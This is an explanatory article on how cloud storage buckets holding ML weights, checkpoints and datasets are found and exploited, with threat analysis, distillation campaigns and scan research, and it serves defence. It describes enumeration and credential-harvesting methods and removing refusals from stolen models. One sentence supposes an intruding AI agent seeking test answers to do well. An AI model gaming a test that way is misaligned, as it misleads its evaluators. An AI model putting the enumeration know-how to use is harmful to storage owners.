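# How cloud storage is searched for machine-learning models and datasets, and how to protect them

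## Buckets, permissions and the files that machine learning leaves in storage

Object storage services, such as Amazon S3, Azure Blob Storage and Google Cloud Storage, keep files as named objects and deliver them over the web. Companies that build machine-learning models rely on these services because training data and trained models are large, and because many machines have to read the same files at once. Strangers can also try the web addresses used to reach the files. Automated tools look for storage that its owners left open, and intruders use stolen credentials to list what an account contains. How far either search gets depends on a few mechanisms, most of them simple, that people often confuse.

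### Names and addresses

Every object sits in a bucket, a named container with its own access rules (Azure calls it a container). Buckets cannot contain other buckets. In an example from AWS's *General purpose buckets overview*, a photo's web address consists of the bucket's name, the region, Amazon's domain and the file's name, in that order. Anyone can send a request to that address, but the permissions on the bucket and the file determine whether the service returns anything.

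Two customers cannot own buckets with the same name, because a bucket's address does not include the customer's name and the service could not determine which bucket a request was for. AWS's 2019 blog post *Amazon S3 Path Deprecation Plan* describes two styles of address. In the older style, the bucket's name follows a slash after a host name that many customers share. In the newer style, the bucket's name is part of the host name, which the internet's directory of names (DNS) translates into a numerical address.

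By default, an S3 bucket name must be unique across all customers within a partition (Amazon's term for a large group of regions). AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* lists four partitions. Google Cloud also requires bucket names to be unique across all its customers. Azure applies the rule one level higher, to the storage account. According to Microsoft Azure's *Storage account overview*, the account name must be unique within Azure, and the address is formed from the account name followed by the container name. A stranger guessing addresses therefore has to get two names right on Azure, but only one on S3 or Google Cloud.

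Because customers share one pool of bucket names, anyone who asks for a taken name gets an error, which reveals that the bucket exists. The name of a deleted bucket goes back into the pool, and AWS warns that its next owner may receive requests meant for the old bucket. A forgotten training job could then read its data from a stranger's bucket or try to save its results there.

In March 2026, AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026) announced that customers could create buckets in a reserved part of the pool, under a suffix that contains their account number and region. Nobody else can claim a name with that suffix, even after the owner deletes the bucket. InfoQ's *AWS S3 Introduces Account-Regional Namespaces* (2026) described the shared pool as a persistent nuisance since 2006, the year S3 opened. The new scheme is optional, and AWS's *Introducing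 account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* explains that customers cannot rename existing buckets into it, so the old names will be around for a long time. The scheme controls only who may own a name. The suffix is a poor secret because it follows a published pattern, and a private bucket still depends on its permissions.

### Existing, listing and reading

In news reports, an "exposed bucket" can mean that the bucket exists, that a stranger can list its contents, or that a stranger can read a particular file.

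Google Cloud tells customers to keep personal information out of bucket names because "anyone can probe for the existence of a bucket". *Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) relied on the fact that a storage service replies differently to an anonymous request depending on whether the name is unused, belongs to a private bucket or belongs to one whose contents anyone can list. A private bucket therefore reveals only its name, but that can be informative if it includes the name of a customer or an unannounced product.

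Listing a bucket returns the names of the objects in it. For machine-learning files, the names alone often show which models a company trains, how many versions it has made and when it last saved one. The list also gives the exact address of every file, which a visitor would otherwise have to guess.

Permission to read the files in a bucket is separate from permission to list them. In 2018, Continella, Polino and colleagues examined 240,461 existing S3 buckets for *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*. Of these, 34,145 listed their contents to anyone, and 27,492 of those held files that anyone could read. The other 6,653 showed their file names but denied access to every file the researchers sampled, up to 30 per bucket. In 6,996 buckets, some of the sampled files were readable and others were not, which is possible because S3 allows each object its own permissions.

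Letting anyone read files but not list them is common enough that Azure has a setting for it. Microsoft Azure's *Configure anonymous read access for containers and blobs* describes three access levels: private, readable file by file without a list, and readable with a list. The middle level protects a file only while nobody else knows or guesses its address. Training software tends to save files under standard names, which makes addresses easier to guess. Addresses also end up in documentation, shared notebooks and the source code of web pages.

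Write access is a further permission, and someone who has it can change what a model does by overwriting a dataset or model file. Cable and colleagues point out that owners sometimes make buckets public deliberately, to host websites or share datasets, so a count of public buckets can include some that are not leaks.

### Policies, keys and links

New S3 buckets and Azure containers are private, so exposure usually begins when someone grants access. On S3, they can do this with an access control list, which gives particular accounts or broad groups rights over one bucket or one object. They can also use a bucket policy, a written rule that can cover many objects at once using patterns and conditions.

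Access control lists and patterns are both easy to misread. One of the groups in S3's access control lists covers "authenticated" users, which, as Continella and colleagues explain, means anyone with an AWS account. An owner may think it means colleagues who have logged in. Mistakes in patterns are harder to notice. For example, a rule meant to publish a folder of sample images may also match the folder of model files next to it. The right to change permissions is itself a permission, and the same researchers found buckets that anonymous users couldn't read but whose access control lists a stranger could rewrite. The stranger could open the bucket, copy the contents and then restore the old settings.

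An access key is a credential that a program uses to act in a cloud account, and the service gives whoever presents it the rights attached to it. Some keys last until somebody revokes them, while temporary ones expire by themselves. Because programs need credentials, keys turn up in scripts, configuration files and logs, and from there in places that outsiders can read. The damage a leaked key can do depends on the rights attached to it. On Azure, a storage account's access keys give access to all the data in the account. Microsoft notes that the roles that let staff manage a storage account do not grant direct access to the data, but do include the right to retrieve these keys. A company that assigns such a role for administrative work therefore also gives staff a way to access the files.

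The third route is the shareable link, which includes the permission in its address. Azure's version is the shared access signature. Prowler, a maker of cloud-security software, recommends it over public access in *Public access level for Blob Containers is not set to private*, because the owner can limit what the link opens and for how long. This is good advice, but the link works for anyone who has it, including someone who finds it in a forwarded message, and an owner in a hurry can issue one that covers a whole storage account and stays valid for years. A bucket can therefore look private in every settings screen while a link to its contents is on a public page.

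### Searching from outside and from inside

Outside enumeration means searching for buckets without using credentials. The searcher guesses names, or collects names that have leaked into web pages, public code and records of DNS traffic, and then checks which buckets respond and how. They can reach only what the owner has opened to everyone. A hard-to-guess name slows the search, and closed permissions stop it, though the searcher can still learn that the bucket exists.

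Inside enumeration begins with a credential. If the credential has the right to list the account's buckets, one kind of request returns their names, so hard-to-guess names give no protection. In Azure, even at the most open setting, an anonymous visitor can list the files in a container but needs credentials to list the containers in the account. The defences against inside enumeration are therefore narrower permissions, shorter-lived keys and alerts when a key that normally reads one bucket is used to look for others.

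Outside researchers can measure public exposure because they see what any stranger sees, but what an intruder did with a stolen key appears only in the victim's own records, if the victim keeps them. S3 logs requests to a bucket only if the owner turns logging on, and it was off for most of the buckets whose settings Continella and colleagues could read.

Someone searching from outside can gain inside access if a public bucket contains access keys. Continella and colleagues describe a case from October 2017 in which a large technology consulting firm left several S3 buckets public, with access keys among the contents. Anyone who found those buckets by name could have used the keys to access whatever they opened.

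### One company's model

Larkmoor is a fictional company that sells record-keeping software to veterinary clinics. It wants to add an assistant that drafts visit summaries and answers questions using each clinic's handbook.

The team first exports four million visit notes into a bucket. This raw dataset contains the names, addresses and telephone numbers of pet owners. An engineer writes a cleaned version, without the personal details, to a second bucket. The team keeps the raw notes in the first bucket in case the cleaning script has a fault and they have to run it again.

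Larkmoor then takes an openly published language model with seven billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and trains it further on the cleaned notes. It rents machines for this in another region, where they are cheaper, and copies the dataset to a bucket there. The machines can use the bucket almost like a local disk. Google Cloud, for example, offers a tool that lets ordinary programs read and write a bucket as if it were a folder, which gives an intruder on the machine the same access.

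Training runs for two weeks, and a crash on the thirteenth day would waste most of that work. So every few hours the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the working figures it needs to resume. The weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. In a common set-up the working figures add 12 bytes per weight, so a full checkpoint takes up about 98 gigabytes, and forty of them nearly four terabytes. The team needs only the latest one or two to recover from a crash. The others stay in storage because somebody may want to compare them and because nobody is responsible for deleting them.

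The final weights go to a release bucket, and the machines that serve customers load the model from there when they start. These 14 gigabytes and the model's code, which is often public, are enough to run the model on anyone's hardware. A checkpoint from the last day of training is nearly as useful to a thief, so a company that locks only the release bucket leaves many other copies exposed in the training bucket.

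Equine clinics want different wording, so Larkmoor trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights that modifies the model's behaviour, instead of retraining the whole model. The adapter takes up less than 100 megabytes and cannot be used without the underlying model. Many companies train only an adapter, on top of a public model, so this small file holds all of the training they paid for. To let the assistant find handbook passages relevant to a question, Larkmoor splits the text into two million passages and converts each into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. The resulting vector index occupies about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Such an index usually stores the original passages beside the numbers, so anyone who copies it also gets the handbooks.

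| File | Who needs to read it | Where further copies come from |
|---|---|---|
| Raw notes | Data engineers, while cleaning | A sample for an outside labelling firm, sent by shareable link |
| Cleaned dataset | Training machines | The second region; subsets that researchers set aside for tests |
| Checkpoints | Training machines after a crash; evaluators | A new one every few hours |
| Final weights | Serving machines | One copy per serving region; old releases in case the new one fails |
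| Adapter | Serving machines for equine clinics | Each round of retraining |
| Vector index | The search service | A rebuild whenever handbooks change; a copy for testing |

Some storage features add to the files left in buckets. Versioning, which AWS recommends as protection against accidental deletion, keeps older versions of an object after somebody overwrites or deletes it. Replication automatically copies objects to other buckets. Both are sensible, but a bucket's policy is not copied with its files, so each new bucket needs its own permissions set correctly. Amazon also promotes its new naming scheme for customers who want a separate bucket for each customer, team or dataset.

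No person or machine at Larkmoor needs access to all six kinds of file. The training machines, for example, need to read the cleaned dataset and write checkpoints, but they don't need the raw notes or the handbooks. Separate keys could limit each person or machine to the files it needs. Under deadline, though, a small team is more likely to create one key that opens everything and paste it into every script. Anyone who gets hold of one of those scripts can then read the raw notes.

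### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about how people search for these files comes from threat analyses, scans, decoy buckets and incident reports. Threat analyses consider what a model or dataset is worth and who could plausibly take it. They can identify a danger before it has harmed anyone, but not how often it occurs. Scans count publicly accessible buckets and describe the files in them, usually from the file names alone. They measure exposure at one moment, not whether anyone has accessed the files. Researchers set up decoy buckets to record who visits and what they do, but part of that traffic comes from other researchers, and decoys reveal little about what happens inside a real company's account. Incident reports describe actual intrusions, often in detail, but cover only those that somebody noticed and chose to publish.

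## Threat analysis: why model weights and datasets are worth stealing

Larkmoor's finished model took weeks to make and fits on a cheap memory stick. Security analysts use contrasts like this to argue that intruders have reason to prefer machine-learning artifacts (files made or used in building a model, such as weights, checkpoints and datasets) to most other things in a cloud account. Their argument has four premises: weights are expensive to produce, small for their cost, usable outside the owner's systems, and no longer subject to the owner's safeguards once copied. These premises hold fairly well for the most capable models but are weaker for the models that ordinary companies keep in storage. Even where they hold, a thief may have a cheaper way to get the same benefit.

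### What a copied model is worth

RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, published an early systematic version of the argument in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which it interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. The report concentrates on the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, because weights are the product of everything expensive about training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights file gets the model without the processors, training data and know-how needed to reproduce it.

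RAND estimates that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. If GPT-4's took up two terabytes, each gigabyte would represent about $39,000 of the model's $78 million training cost, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer the whole file in only about four and a half hours. But the transfer would create hours of unusual traffic, and RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders. Smaller companies lack this advantage. At the same speed, Larkmoor's 14 gigabytes could be transferred in under two minutes and its adapter in less than a second.

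To use the weights, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights), according to RAND. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many employees have to know it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights. RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, the money reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

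The last premise is that the owner loses control of a stolen model. A company that offers a model as a service can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this with a stolen copy, and it cannot recall the file. Whoever holds the copy can also train it further to remove its refusals. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern models from Meta and Mistral.

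These premises are mostly about what the owner spent and stands to lose. To a thief, a file is worth no more than the cheapest other way of getting the same ability, and that alternative gets cheaper over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's successor to the 2024 report, says that for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate held and computing prices stayed the same, matching a $78 million model two years later would cost about $10 million in computing. Stolen weights therefore lose value quickly, and an old checkpoint left in a training bucket may be worth very little to anyone outside the company.

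### What makes a dataset worth taking

RAND left training data out of its main analysis, partly because developers often collect it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. A thief gains little from a copy of the public web, but a dataset is worth stealing if it contains something they cannot easily get elsewhere.

The data is often personal. A criminal could use the pet owners' details in Larkmoor's raw notes for fraud, or sell them, without any knowledge of machine learning or special hardware. The criminal could also put pressure on the company by threatening to publish them, since it may have legal duties to the people concerned and has customers to lose. Machine learning makes this old problem worse by giving a company a reason to gather records from many systems into one bucket, in a format that any program can read.

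Trade secrets are harder to recognise in a list of files. A vector index may contain a client's internal handbooks, and a few thousand examples marked as good or bad answers may show how a company's experts make decisions. Training code and experiment notes can be even more useful to a competitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this know-how "algorithmic insights" and consider it harder to contain than weights, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. They also note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, so a rival could learn from a stolen model without offering it to customers.

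Developers keep evaluation questions and answers out of the training data so that they can measure what a model has learned. Someone who trains a model on stolen answers can get a high score without the ability being tested. Even if the thief only publishes the file, the owner can no longer rely on the test. A test set may be a megabyte of text that took specialists months to write, so it is a better example than most weights of a small file that is expensive to produce.

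AI developers already buy transcripts of other people's conversations with American models to use as training data, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some of the sellers resell access to models and save their customers' conversations without telling them. A company may not think of the assistant conversations it stores in a bucket as a dataset, but they could also be used for training.

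### Who could take the files

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. The lowest consists of amateurs, including experienced hackers who attack at random. Above them are professional opportunists, who put moderate effort into an attack or do not choose a particular victim. The middle class combines major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The upper two classes cover operations by states and similar institutions. The fourth consists of standard operations, which leading institutions can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and the fifth consists of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND pairs each class with a level of security intended to stop it.

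The same report lists 38 ways to reach model weights and rates from one to five how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each in a single operation. Eight are probably out of reach for the lower three classes but feasible for states. Several can give direct access to a bucket, including exposed credentials, incorrect settings, and copies with weaker protection than the original. RAND warns that one such copy can undo an otherwise thorough defence, and at Larkmoor any of the forty checkpoints could be that copy.

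RAND asked its experts how feasible each method would be for someone already trying to steal weights, so the scores don't show whether attackers prefer weights. The 2026 successor keeps the five classes, lists 44 ways to obtain know-how, and leaves each organisation to judge which of its assets an adversary is likely to want.

RAND's ranking of skill may also be out of date. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several financially motivated criminals and a state espionage operator, each of whom used its models to sustain attacks on several victims at once. Anthropic judges that these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If that is right, amateurs can now use methods that RAND assigned to professionals. But better methods do not give amateurs a new use for a stolen language model, so predictions of what attackers look for may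 stay accurate longer than predictions of what they can reach.

### Finding and collecting the files

MITRE, another US non-profit, maintains catalogues of attackers' methods that many security teams use to plan and compare their defences. The July 2026 version of its catalogue for AI systems, *ATLAS* (2026), groups techniques under 16 tactics, the aims an attacker pursues at different points in an operation. The tactics include discovery (learning what AI systems and files the victim has), collection (gathering the useful ones) and exfiltration (getting them out). MITRE lists object stores among the common sources for collection, alongside software and model repositories.

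The MITRE technique closest to outside enumeration is *Acquire Public AI Artifacts*, in which an attacker searches public sources, including cloud storage, for models, datasets, configurations and the software used in training. MITRE expects attackers to be particularly interested in files hosted by the victim or associated with it, since these may correspond to what the victim runs in production. *Discover AI Artifacts* describes a similar search of private sources by an intruder who is already inside. *AI Artifact Collection* covers gathering the artifacts, which include models, datasets and the records produced when people interact with a model.

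According to MITRE, an attacker can also use a stolen model, or a stand-in built from the victim's data, to prepare inputs that fool the real system. If a bank used a small model to flag suspicious payments, a fraudster with a copy could test thousands of invented payments in private and send only one that passes. The copy would be useful even if the model cost only a few hundred dollars to train. A free model from the internet would not be a reliable substitute, because the fraudster needs to know how the bank's model behaves.

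The catalogue grades the maturity of techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realised. Realised is the highest grade and means that real attackers have used the technique. MITRE grades the acquisition of public artifacts as realised. PromptRiskDB's *AI Artifact Collection*, a copy of the collection record, shows the same grade, but PromptRiskDB's copy of the discovery record shows only demonstrated. This is odd, since an intruder generally has to find a file before collecting it. Investigators probably find it easier to establish that files left a system than to reconstruct how the intruder looked for them. A grade of realised means that the technique has been used at least once. It doesn't show how often, or what else the same intruder took.

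### Why a thief might leave the weights behind

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, lower the value of many private files. A thief who wants a capable model without safeguards can train a published one further, without breaking in or risking arrest. RAND accepts that there is no value in guarding individual copies of a model that is already public. Larkmoor's model began as a published one, so only what it learned from the cleaned visit notes is the company's own. A rival maker of veterinary software might want that, but almost anybody else would do better to download the original.

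The cost of running a stolen model is a further obstacle, especially for the largest models. RAND's half a cent per thousand tokens is a price per unit of work, but a thief first needs enough machines to hold the model. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each, leaving no room for the calculations. Newer processors hold more, but an amateur would still have to rent the equipment for a frontier model, which leaves a record, or take over somebody else's. This is less of an obstacle for a state or a large company, and it hardly applies to Larkmoor's model, which can run on a single powerful graphics card.

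Stolen model weights are harder to sell than a stolen credential. A buyer can test an access key in seconds and use it immediately. Someone buying weights has to move a large file, find hardware to run it and check that it is the promised model rather than a renamed public one. A legitimate company that bought the weights would risk being exposed and sued whenever an employee left. Extortion doesn't require a buyer, but a threat to publish the weights works only if publication would seriously hurt the owner. This reasoning is based on incentives, not observed sales, and most of these difficulties would disappear if a wealthy buyer commissioned the theft.

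Many people who might want a stolen model need only its answers. They can get these by using someone else's account or server at the owner's expense, which security companies call LLMjacking. They don't have to store the model or buy hardware, and they can switch to a better version when its maker releases one. However, the owner can cut them off, and the provider's safeguards still apply.

### Copying abilities through the answers

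Distillation gives a competitor a more lasting benefit by copying a model's abilities without taking its weights. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and uses them to train its own model. Companies often use this standard technique to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. RAND included distillation in its 38 methods in 2024, but the experts it consulted were uncertain how feasible the AI-specific methods were.

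By September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation had issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies report that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and conclude that it makes building a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper. They also dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

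The warning's lists of copied models are a poor basis for working out what each model learned from another. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for two of its models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek copied from. The list for Moonshot AI includes a model whose weights OpenAI gives away. These entries do not undermine the general finding.

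Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with its service between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, whose activity peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 23 million exchanges in the same months to Moonshot AI, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the company had accused three developers of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune also questioned where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic competes with the companies it names, and outsiders cannot check the counts against its logs. The counts also don't show how much of a rival's progress came from these exchanges.

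Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was more guarded, saying that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A distilled model may do well on the kinds of question it was trained on but fall short elsewhere, whereas a copy of the weights performs exactly like the original.

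For a company that can already train large models, distillation still has advantages over theft. The company can move on to distilling each new release, whereas a stolen file stays as it was on the day of the theft. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic also says that the original model's safeguards do not transfer to the distilled one, so freedom from control is a weaker reason to prefer theft than it first appears.

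Providers can defend against distillation in ways that would not work against someone who already had the weights. The agencies recommend watching for unusual patterns of use, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can move suspects to a less capable model without telling them. A distiller can therefore never be sure how good the training data is. Distillation also requires the ability to query the model. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the general public. For a model like that, stealing the weights may be an outsider's only way to get its abilities.

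The trade that supports distillation also creates demand for access keys. According to Anthropic, the resellers who supply these developers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and often use keys that belong to legitimate companies. A bucket that contains no model can still be useful to this trade if somebody has left a key in it.

### What each kind of attacker should want

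Given the objections, whether an intruder who can recognise model weights will go for them depends on what that intruder can use. The four premises alone would imply that every such intruder would. RAND put criminal groups and insiders together in its middle class because defending against them takes a similar level of investment, but they want different things, so this analysis has to separate them.

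| Attacker | What the analysis predicts they would seek | Likely interest in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Whatever is open and usable at once, such as access keys or personal data | Low, apart from curiosity about models small enough to run at home |
| Professional opportunists | Access keys, accounts with paid model access and records they can sell quickly | Low, unless they already have a buyer |
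| Criminal groups | Personal and customer data that supports extortion, including raw training data | Moderate, as an additional threat against a company whose model is its main asset |
| Insiders and industrial spies | Private models, training methods, specialist datasets and evaluation answers | High, because they know which files are original and who could use them |
| States, standard operations | Files that serve an existing intelligence need, including personal records and military technology | Depends on whether public models or distillation would be enough |
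| States, top-priority operations | The most capable unreleased models and the know-how behind them | High |

The predictions for states are the hardest to check, because the most capable attackers are the least likely to appear in a published report. One case in Anthropic's report does fit the table. A Russian espionage operator stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the system's design. The operator was already interested in Ukrainian drones, and the AI component mattered because it was part of one.

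RAND's attacker classes include only people and their organisations. In an agent-driven intrusion, where a language model chooses and carries out the steps, the target will probably depend on the agent's task. An agent told to find saleable data will probably behave like a professional opportunist. An agent trying to do well in a test might look for the answers.

An intruder with the single key that opens all of Larkmoor's buckets could choose what to take. If weights are the preferred target, the access records should show downloads from the release and training buckets first. If the objections are right, most criminals should go to the raw notes, or to scripts that might contain more keys, and leave the four terabytes of checkpoints alone. Copying every bucket would show no preference, and a report of stolen model files is very weak evidence of one unless it describes what else the intruder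 could have taken.

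## Scans of public storage: how buckets are found and what they hold

Researchers who measure how much cloud storage is open to the public search from outside, without a key like the one that opens all of Larkmoor's buckets. Their results therefore depend on which bucket names they can guess or collect.

### Why no complete survey exists

Ordinary servers are much easier to survey than storage buckets. Every server directly reachable from the internet has a numerical address, and IPv4, the older and still very common type, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. Scanning software can try them all in less than a day, so a researcher can calculate what share of the servers that answered had a particular fault.

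Scanning IP addresses doesn't find individual buckets, because a provider serves huge numbers of them through the same machines and uses the name in each request to pick one out. Cable and colleagues calculate that the naming rules of Amazon, Google and Alibaba allow roughly 10¹⁰¹ names, which is 10⁶² times the number of addresses in IPv6, the successor to IPv4. A machine testing a billion names a second would need more than 10⁸⁴ years to test them all.

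*Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024), an article on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific region's internet address registry, notes that there is no public database of S3 bucket names. Only the providers have complete lists, so everyone else works from a sample without knowing how many buckets exist in total.

### Where the names come from

Guessing works because people choose bucket names they can remember. For their 2018 study, Continella and colleagues generated 8.6 million candidate names from short combinations of characters, dictionary words and slightly altered versions of both. Of these, 132,686, or about one in 65, matched existing buckets. Single words, altered or not, accounted for 93% of the buckets found, while combinations of two words accounted for under 3%, despite making up 62% of the guesses.

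Other bucket names leak through DNS, because some security companies collect records of the host names that computers look up. Continella and colleagues used these records to find another 105,307 buckets. An owner can't do much to prevent this, since a name may enter the records whenever someone uses the bucket from a network that contributes to them.

Links are the third source. Many websites load pictures and scripts from buckets, so the page's source code contains the addresses. The same researchers found 2,468 buckets by visiting the home pages of the million most popular websites and searching an index of page source code. Programmers also leave addresses in code they publish. Cable and colleagues found 4,444 existing buckets this way, and 16,998 through an ordinary web search engine.

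The resulting lists overlap little. Cable and colleagues used three collections of DNS records, and more than half of the existing buckets in each one appeared in none of their other sources. So each list probably covers only a small part of all existing buckets.

### How many buckets were open in 2018

Continella and colleagues checked their 240,461 buckets between February and June 2018. Anyone could list the contents of 14.2% of them, read at least some files in 11.4% and add files to 2.7%. The paper's introduction gives lower rates (11.0%, 8.5% and 2.3%), but the counts in its results support the higher ones.

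Testing these permissions raises an ethical problem, because the obvious way to check whether a stranger can read a file is to read it. The researchers instead requested only the file's headers, which show whether the service would deliver it. They could test write access only by writing, so they tried to save a new file under a long random name. In that file, they told the owner about the fault and how to fix it.

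The open buckets held 5.3 billion files, more than half of them photographs in one common format. Judging by file names, only 249 of the 27,492 readable buckets contained copies of databases, and 169 contained backups. About 19% of the writable buckets contained programs or source code that a stranger could have replaced. The researchers also found that an attacker could have tampered with 191 websites because the sites loaded files from writable buckets or from bucket names that no longer had an owner.

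In the larger collection that Cable and colleagues analysed in 2021, strangers had already used such permissions to leave 7,475 warning messages in 4,769 public buckets. The owners of 46% of these buckets kept uploading files afterwards, in some cases for years, apparently without noticing the warnings.

These figures are old. In 2021, AWS buckets updated in the past year were on average four times as likely to have dangerous permissions as those last updated ten years earlier, suggesting that the problem was getting worse. Since April 2023, AWS has blocked public access to new buckets by default, but this change doesn't close old buckets. An old rate could therefore be too high for storage created today and still roughly right for forgotten storage.

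### Learning from names that have leaked

People make up bucket names much as they make up passwords, from familiar words, numbers and habits, and a stranger who guesses either may gain something. Research on passwords has shown that software can learn these habits from large collections of leaked passwords and then guess much better than by trying random characters. Cable and colleagues applied this idea to storage with a system called Stratosphere. It learns from bucket names that have leaked through DNS records, web search and public code, generates new names in the same style, and checks which exist at Amazon, Google and Alibaba.

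Guessing bucket names works because they are less varied than they look. About 60% of the leaked names contained a recognisable word, and five general structures accounted for 60% of all names. The researchers estimate that someone with a good dictionary would need about 100 billion guesses to find a name of median difficulty, but only about 10,000 if they already knew its structure. Guessing methods like this can't find the truly random parts of a name, although the researchers warn owners not to rely on them for protection.

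Five versions of Stratosphere found 599,016 buckets, of which 393,598 were found by only one version and no other source. To see what earlier methods had missed, the researchers rebuilt the scanner from the 2018 paper and compared the results. Over the same period, the best version of Stratosphere found 1.4 times as many buckets with sensitive files as the rebuilt scanner, and 2.4 times as many with dangerous permissions.

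The main reason was that the rebuilt scanner mostly found very simple names. Among the public buckets the researchers knew of from DNS and web search, those with sensitive files or dangerous permissions were twice as likely as the others to have hard-to-guess names. The researchers estimate that a scanner able to find names as complex as those in the largest DNS collection would have found 3.2 times as many buckets with sensitive files from the same number of guesses. The paper doesn't explain the connection. Companies with a lot of data may also have naming schemes that produce long names, and owners may be less careful with buckets whose names they consider obscure.

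The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original scanner. Over 99% of the names the rebuilt version found were three or four characters long, but such short combinations accounted for less than 4% of the buckets the 2018 team found by guessing. The 2018 paper omits several settings, so Cable and colleagues had to choose their own. The original study also took 44% of its buckets from DNS records, which contain more complex names. Still, a lightly altered dictionary word is also a simple name, so the criticism probably holds to a lesser degree.

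Cable and colleagues combined Stratosphere's finds with their other sources, which gave them 2.1 million existing buckets. Anyone could list the contents of about 173,000 of them. (The paper calls this 13%, but it is about 8%.) They compared the file names in these public buckets with 60 patterns typical of sensitive files and found matches in 10.6% of the buckets. Backups appeared in 6%, copies of databases in 4% and cryptographic keys in 3.6%. The 10.6% applies only to public buckets, although people often quote it as though it applied to all cloud storage. It amounts to roughly 18,000 buckets, or less than 1% of those in the study.

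A matching name is also only a clue to a file's contents, because a backup may be empty or encrypted and a key may have expired. After a closer look at the names, the researchers were confident enough in ten cases to notify somebody. These cases included a travel agency's bucket with more than 8,000 travel documents, including passports, and a defence contractor's bucket whose documents strangers could list but not open. Six notifications got a reply, and five of the buckets stayed public.

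### Working keys and the owners' response

In *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed* (2025), El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich, from Leiden University and Delft University of Technology, looked inside files from open buckets to find out whether leaked credentials still worked. They started with a commercial index that listed 453,296 open buckets at four providers on 19 January 2024. They selected ten types of configuration, data and program files and spent 48 days downloading every one under 100 megabytes. This produced about nine million files from 21,756 buckets, fewer than 5% of those in the index.

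Software then searched the files for text in the format of a credential and tested each candidate without reading or changing the owner's data. The researchers counted only the 215 credentials that still worked, which were in 192 files, or 0.0036% of the files left after removing duplicates. Of the 215, 100 were AWS access keys and 32 were Google Cloud keys. Six gave access to OpenAI's models, so an open bucket could also lead to stolen model access, or LLMjacking.

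The total is a minimum, since the method missed other types of file and any credential that the researchers couldn't test harmlessly. As a check, they downloaded the complete contents of 400 randomly chosen buckets, 100 from each provider, and found one more working credential, in a compressed archive. Open buckets with working keys therefore seem to be rare, but a single key can expose far more than the bucket it is stored in. One key in a government organisation's bucket gave access to data in 230 other buckets, which an outside scan might never have found. Another opened the control panel of a company's security software, where an intruder could have switched off the protection.

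The researchers identified the owners in 160 cases and began notifying them on 15 April 2024 through CSIRT.global, a Dutch volunteer organisation that handles reports of security faults. By 15 September, the owners had acted on 95 of the 160 leaks, including 26 that they fixed within a day. Only 20 organisations replied, so most of those that acted did so without replying.

| What the owner did | Leaks |
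|---|---|
| Cancelled the credential and closed both the file and the bucket | 19 |
| Cancelled the credential and closed the file | 18 |
| Cancelled the credential only | 33 |
| Closed the file, or the file and the bucket, but left the credential working | 25 |
| Nothing | 65 |

The 25 owners who closed their files without cancelling the exposed keys left the more urgent problem unsolved, because anyone who had already copied a key could go on using it. El Yadmani and colleagues suggest that these owners may have been afraid of interrupting programs that depended on the keys. That is plausible, and a company like Larkmoor, with one key pasted into every script, would face the same difficulty. The government organisation closed its file a day after the notification, but the file was public again within a week, perhaps because an automatic process had uploaded it with the old permissions.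 A month after that, the organisation had closed the file again but still hadn't cancelled the key.

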